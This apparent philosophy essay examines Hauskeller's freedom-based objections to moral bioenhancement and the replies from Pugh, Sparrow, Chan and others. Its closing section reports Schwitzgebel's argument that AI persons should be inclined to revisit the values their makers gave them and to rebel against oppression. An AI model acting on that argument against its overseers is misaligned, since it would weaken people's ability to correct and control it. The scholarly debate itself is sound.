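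Frankfurt's theory has trouble with a more thorough treatment. If the doctors had also made Alex ashamed of his violence and glad to be rid of it, his actions would match what he wanted to want, and he would count as free under the theory. Yet many people would find this treatment more sinister than the nausea. Pugh discusses philosophers who respond by adding a condition about where desires came from. On some versions of this view, a desire isn't truly a person's own if somebody else produced it by bypassing her control over her mind.

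On any of these theories, then, most gentle treatments would leave people free, at least if they were taken voluntarily. This weakens the half of Hauskeller's dilemma that concerns lost choice. He has less at stake here than one might expect, because according to Pugh, he denies in his 2017 article that genuinely free choice exists. He cares about freedom from other people's control. But if people never had free choice, he can't also object that a treatment would destroy it.

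### Blocking the harm instead

Sarah Chan, in her commentary on Hauskeller's 2017 article, proposes blocking the harmful result without interfering with the choice. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse an order for smallpox virus genes. The customer is still free to want an epidemic and to try to start one, and he is to blame for trying. In Pugh's terms, he has lost some freedom of action but none of his freedom of choice.

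Harris could object that a choice isn't worth much if it can't lead to anything. But locked doors and prisons also stop people from carrying out their plans, and few people would give up either for that reason. If Hauskeller values the ability to choose evil, he should find the proposal attractive, because people keep that ability and nobody has altered their minds. The proposal also gives potential victims most of what they want from moral bioenhancement, though they might prefer neighbours who didn't want to kill them at all.

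Such checks work only if somebody recognises the dangerous act in time. A researcher developing a vaccine and a terrorist making a weapon may order much the same equipment, and the terrorist needs to get past the checks only once. By the same arithmetic as for a partial treatment, checks that stopped 90 per cent of attempts would still leave a risk of about 63 per cent over ten years. But they would work on people who had refused the drug.

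## Is it worse to be made good by someone else?

Hauskeller's second argument is about altering other people's minds, which a company that refuses to sell smallpox genes doesn't do. The argument would apply even if the altered person could still do wrong. The philosopher Jonny Anomaly quotes the main passage in *Better Humans?*, his review of Hauskeller's book of the same name. In that passage, Hauskeller writes that engineered people would be "mere puppets hanging from strings", lacking freedom less because they couldn't do evil than because somebody else had decided what counts as evil and programmed them accordingly.

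This argument is more promising than the one about the freedom to do wrong. It requires only the premise that people shouldn't be under one another's control, which most people already accept. You can accept the argument without believing that a murderer deserves credit for murdering freely, and without settling what free will is.

### Puppets and products

When a puppet bows, nobody thinks the puppet is polite. If anyone is being polite, it is the puppeteer. Hauskeller thinks much the same about people whose kindness somebody else has installed. But a puppeteer has to keep pulling the strings, whereas many of the treatments that philosophers discuss would involve no further control once they had been given. One can object that somebody still has power over the enhanced person, or that somebody made her to a specification, and the two objections don't always apply together.

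In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2014), Sparrow develops the complaint about power. He borrows an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines a slave whose kindly master could thwart any of his plans but never does. Most people still think the slave is unfree, because he lives as he likes only while his master stays kind. The slave is dominated, meaning that someone else has the power to interfere with him at will, even if they never use it. Sparrow thinks the God Machine likewise dominates even people it never interferes with, and removes their freedom altogether, because the techniques it uses to stop murderers could also control anyone's motives about anything.

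"Altogether" seems too strong. An army could overthrow the government that commands it, but that doesn't make everyone in a country with an army a slave. For Pettit, a lot depends on whether the people subject to a power can hold it to account, so a treatment programme under real democratic control might not dominate anyone. That condition is hard to meet, though, when the programme changes the minds of the people who would have to hold it to account.

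Domination describes well what is wrong with an implant that somebody else can adjust. It fits much less well when parents order a single genetic change before their child is born. Once the parents are dead, nobody has power over the child's mind, but Hauskeller's objection to engineered goodness would remain.

Here he borrows from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose book *The Future of Human Nature* came out in English in 2003. Habermas accepted genetic interventions that prevent serious disease but opposed those that enhance a child. He distinguished things that grow, like a tree, from things that someone makes for a purpose, like a table, which can be judged by whether it turned out as the carpenter intended. Habermas thought that people had so far been able to regard one another as equals partly because nobody had designed anybody else. A designer would be the programmer and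 the designed person the programmed, and they could never change places.

Hauskeller extends this worry from genes to moral bioenhancement in general. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* quotes his fear that people would stop seeing themselves as free and equal beings guided by norms and reasons, and would become "means to the end of morality" instead of ends in themselves. Pugh thinks this gives Hauskeller an advantage over Harris because it explains why the freedom at stake could matter more than preventing harm. If people no longer saw each other as free equals, little would remain of the morality the treatment was meant to promote.

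But this is partly a prediction about how people would see each other, and it may be wrong. When the first IVF baby was born in 1978, some critics feared that people would regard such children as manufactured goods. Millions have been born since, and hardly anyone sees them that way. Hauskeller could fairly reply that the comparison is limited, because IVF doctors don't choose a child's values. But it gives some reason to think that people can know a lot about how someone came to exist and still treat her as an equal.

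### Don't nature and parents do the same?

Anomaly replies that Hauskeller is describing the condition people are already in, because their biochemistry has "engineered" them to have certain moral dispositions and to act on them. He finds it strange to think that deliberately changing what evolution produced would reduce people's ability to act as they wish, when it might well increase it. Danaher similarly argues that people choose neither their genes nor their upbringing, which together account for much of their character.

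The best answer open to Hauskeller is that nature is not an agent. Evolution had no plan for human beings and can't be their master, however much it influenced them. Anomaly relies on this fact later in his review, when he criticises the philosopher Michael Sandel's view that people should accept life as a gift. He objects that nature can't give gifts because it has no intentions. By the same reasoning, a person shaped only by evolution isn't a puppet, because she has no puppeteer.

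This also answers Persson and Savulescu's comparison between men and women. Pugh points out that someone who objects to control by others can agree that women's greater altruism doesn't make them less free, since nobody gave it to them in order to get something from them, and still reject a drug that makes men equally altruistic.

Sparrow's view implies that two people with exactly the same brain can differ in how free they are, and he accepts this openly. He thinks freedom is partly a relation between people, so it matters who caused a change and how, even if the effects on the neurons are identical. Suppose two short-tempered men both wake up gentle, one because of a small stroke and the other because a neighbour drugged his tea. The second man has a grievance that the first lacks, and he is certainly also less free if the neighbour still has a key to his kitchen. If the neighbour has died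 and nobody else has the drug, it seems more natural to say that the second man was wronged but is now about as free as the man who had the stroke.

Upbringing is a harder case for Hauskeller than nature because parents have intentions. Prison governors do too, and Pugh uses the example of Baker-Miller pink, a paint colour that a 1979 article credited with making people less aggressive. Painting a prisoner's cell pink influences him without reasoning with him or asking his permission, but it seems permissible. According to Pugh, this leaves Hauskeller with a dilemma. If freedom from this sort of influence is valuable enough to outweigh preventing murders, painting the cell pink is a terrible thing to do. If it is only moderately valuable, the paint is fine, but then a drug that prevents murders may be fine too.

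Hauskeller could reply that people perceive the influences in their surroundings and so have more control over them than over a drug, a point Pugh mentions without assessing. The prisoner can see the paint, find out what it is for, resent it and look at the floor, and he leaves it behind when he leaves the cell. A drug in his food gives him none of these opportunities. This reply seems right, but it makes the loss of freedom a matter of degree. Hauskeller would then have to say how much loss of control is too much and weigh that loss against the harm the drug prevents, which is the kind of calculation Persson and Savulescu wanted.

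### Teaching and treating

Sparrow draws on Habermas to explain why it is all right to teach a child to be kind without her consent, but not to give her a drug that has the same effect. Moral education works mostly through language. An adult who tells a child not to hit people has to be able, if she asks, to give reasons that she ought to accept. The child may argue back, and occasionally she'll be right and the adult will have to change his mind. Sparrow thinks this makes teacher and pupil moral equals, even when the pupil is a baby who can't argue yet. But someone who alters another person's brain is working on an object rather than talking to someone, and his work can be judged only by whether it succeeds.

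Persson and Savulescu reply that early teaching is just as irresistible as a biomedical treatment. A three-year-old cannot assess what her parents tell her about sharing, and by the time she can, they have already influenced the mind she assesses it with.

Hauskeller rejects the comparison, and there is a good case for rejecting it. A lesson usually comes with a reason that the child can later use to challenge the teacher. A girl whose father tells her that hitting is wrong because it hurts may one day ask him why he hits the dog. If he had instead given her a drug that made her gentler, he would not have given her a reason she could use to challenge him.

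Much moral education isn't like this. Parents reward and punish small children long before they explain anything. Sparrow grants in a note that Habermas may exaggerate how much of education is conversation and overlook the part that is brute conditioning. But he says the claim is about the basic logic of teaching and treating, not about which is more effective or harder to resist.

That reply doesn't quite work. If the duty to have good reasons is enough to make a parent and a baby equals, even though the baby can't understand those reasons, a doctor with good reasons for a treatment would seem to meet the same standard. Parents have good reasons for vaccinating babies, and few people think this treats the babies as objects. The remaining difference is a practical one about how easily people can revise what others have done to them, and it doesn't always favour teaching. A child raised in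 a closed sect may find it harder to change her mind than an adult on an antidepressant would find it to stop taking the tablets.

### Who decides what counts as evil?

Chan objects that standards of goodness are always socially made, so if people lose their freedom when others decide what is evil, everyone has already lost it. A boy in ancient Sparta learned to admire things that would horrify a Quaker, but both got their standards from other people.

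Hauskeller can reply that "others" covers very different arrangements. Millions of people made English, and none of them is in charge of it. Anyone can coin a word or refuse to use one. A ministry that could alter people's brains so that certain sentences no longer occurred to them would have a different kind of power, even though English would still be socially made. Moral standards also come out of a long argument among people who disagree, whereas a treatment requires someone to pick a version. Sparrow notes that anyone running a real programme would have to decide how much altruism matters compared with justice or freedom from bias, and which combinations are best. Even if most voters supported the programme, it would impose their view on the rest.

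A perfect police force looks like a counterexample. If the police stopped every crime before it happened, people would lose the ability to commit crimes, and few would miss it. Hauskeller answers that the danger lies in who decides what counts as a crime.

In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for having sex with another man, and he accepted hormone treatment as the alternative to prison. A perfect police force at that time would have been a disaster for gay men, but a perfect moral treatment would have been worse in one way, because the men would have stopped wanting what the law forbade. Under the police, people would still have resented the law and could have campaigned against it until Parliament changed it, as it did for England and Wales in 1967. After the treatment, the people with most reason to object might have been grateful for the treatment.

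The philosopher William James gave a more general reason for caution in an 1891 essay, where he wrote that there could be no final truth in ethics until the last human being had lived and had his say. If he was right, nobody should make today's moral views permanent, because later generations may learn more about how to live.

This is probably the best argument on Hauskeller's side, but it is about the risk of error. It gives no reason to object to a treatment whose makers happened to be right, whereas Hauskeller thinks there is something wrong with being their product even then. It is also weaker for the worst acts, because Parliament won't turn out to be wrong about torturing children. Persson and Savulescu can therefore keep the list of forbidden acts very short, though people disagree even about whether "murder" includes euthanasia and abortion.

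### Slaves of their earlier selves

Hauskeller extends the argument from people engineered by others to volunteers, who he thinks would become slaves of their earlier selves. A woman who takes a permanent treatment at twenty decides what she will find good and evil at fifty, when she will have no say in it.

Sparrow mostly agrees with Hauskeller, but not on this point. He says that self-enhancement is at worst the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one, and that people have a right to that within limits. Danaher and Chan both point out that every choice binds a later self. For example, having a child at twenty-five settles a great deal about a woman's life at forty, but nobody says that her younger self enslaved her.

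Hauskeller's best answer is that most choices limit what a person can do later without determining what she will think of the choice. A man who studied law instead of music can spend his forties wishing he had kept up the cello. When Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, he still wanted to go to them and struggled against the ropes. A pill that made their song sound dull would have removed that desire, so he would have had no reason to struggle.

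But it isn't obvious that the pill is worse than the ropes, and Ulysses might reasonably have preferred it. Ordinary choices also change how people judge things, sometimes on purpose. A man may enter a monastery partly to become someone who no longer cares about money. If it works, he won't regret his choice, but his lack of regret hardly makes him a slave.

The word "slave" also fits badly because an earlier self can't give new orders as a master can, so there is no domination in Pettit's sense. Pugh notes that even philosophers who think a desire isn't really yours if it bypassed your control can make an exception for valid consent, since consenting is a way of controlling your future mind. That leaves Hauskeller with a narrower worry about irreversible treatments. A twenty-year-old who fixes her values for life is betting that she has nothing important left to learn about them. A daily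 tablet is less risky, unless it makes her never want to stop taking it.

### People who never had other values

Alex had violent desires before the doctors treated him, and the woman of twenty had her own values before she took the treatment. Chan asks about children whose makers create them unable to do evil. Nobody would override what such a child wanted, and no earlier self would enslave a later one. If nobody could adjust the child afterwards, nobody would dominate her either. Hauskeller would have only the product argument left. He could say that the child must live by somebody else's list of evils and never gets a chance to question it. That is a serious complaint if the list is long or mistaken, but it's hard to see what the child loses if the list contains only torture.

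Danaher cites a related case from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends building a robot that wants to do the ironing. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, reports that Petersen compares such robots to employees and argues that if a person can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, so can a robot.

Schwitzgebel disagrees if the robot is a person, with moral standing like a human being's. His example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose makers designed her to want nothing more than to serve one child. Klara is happy, but Schwitzgebel thinks her makers created a slave who couldn't want to be free. A human dishwasher took the job because it suited him and can leave when it doesn't, whereas Klara never puts herself first. Schwitzgebel argues that persons should be inclined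 to reconsider the values their makers gave them, and to rebel if others oppress them.

Schwitzgebel doesn't cite Hauskeller, but both argue that designing someone to be content with her values doesn't make it all right to have chosen them for her. But Schwitzgebel bases this on self-respect, and a robot that couldn't torture anyone might still have plenty of that. He also allows exceptions. He thinks it could be reasonable to build one safe and obedient AI person if that were the only way to save humanity.
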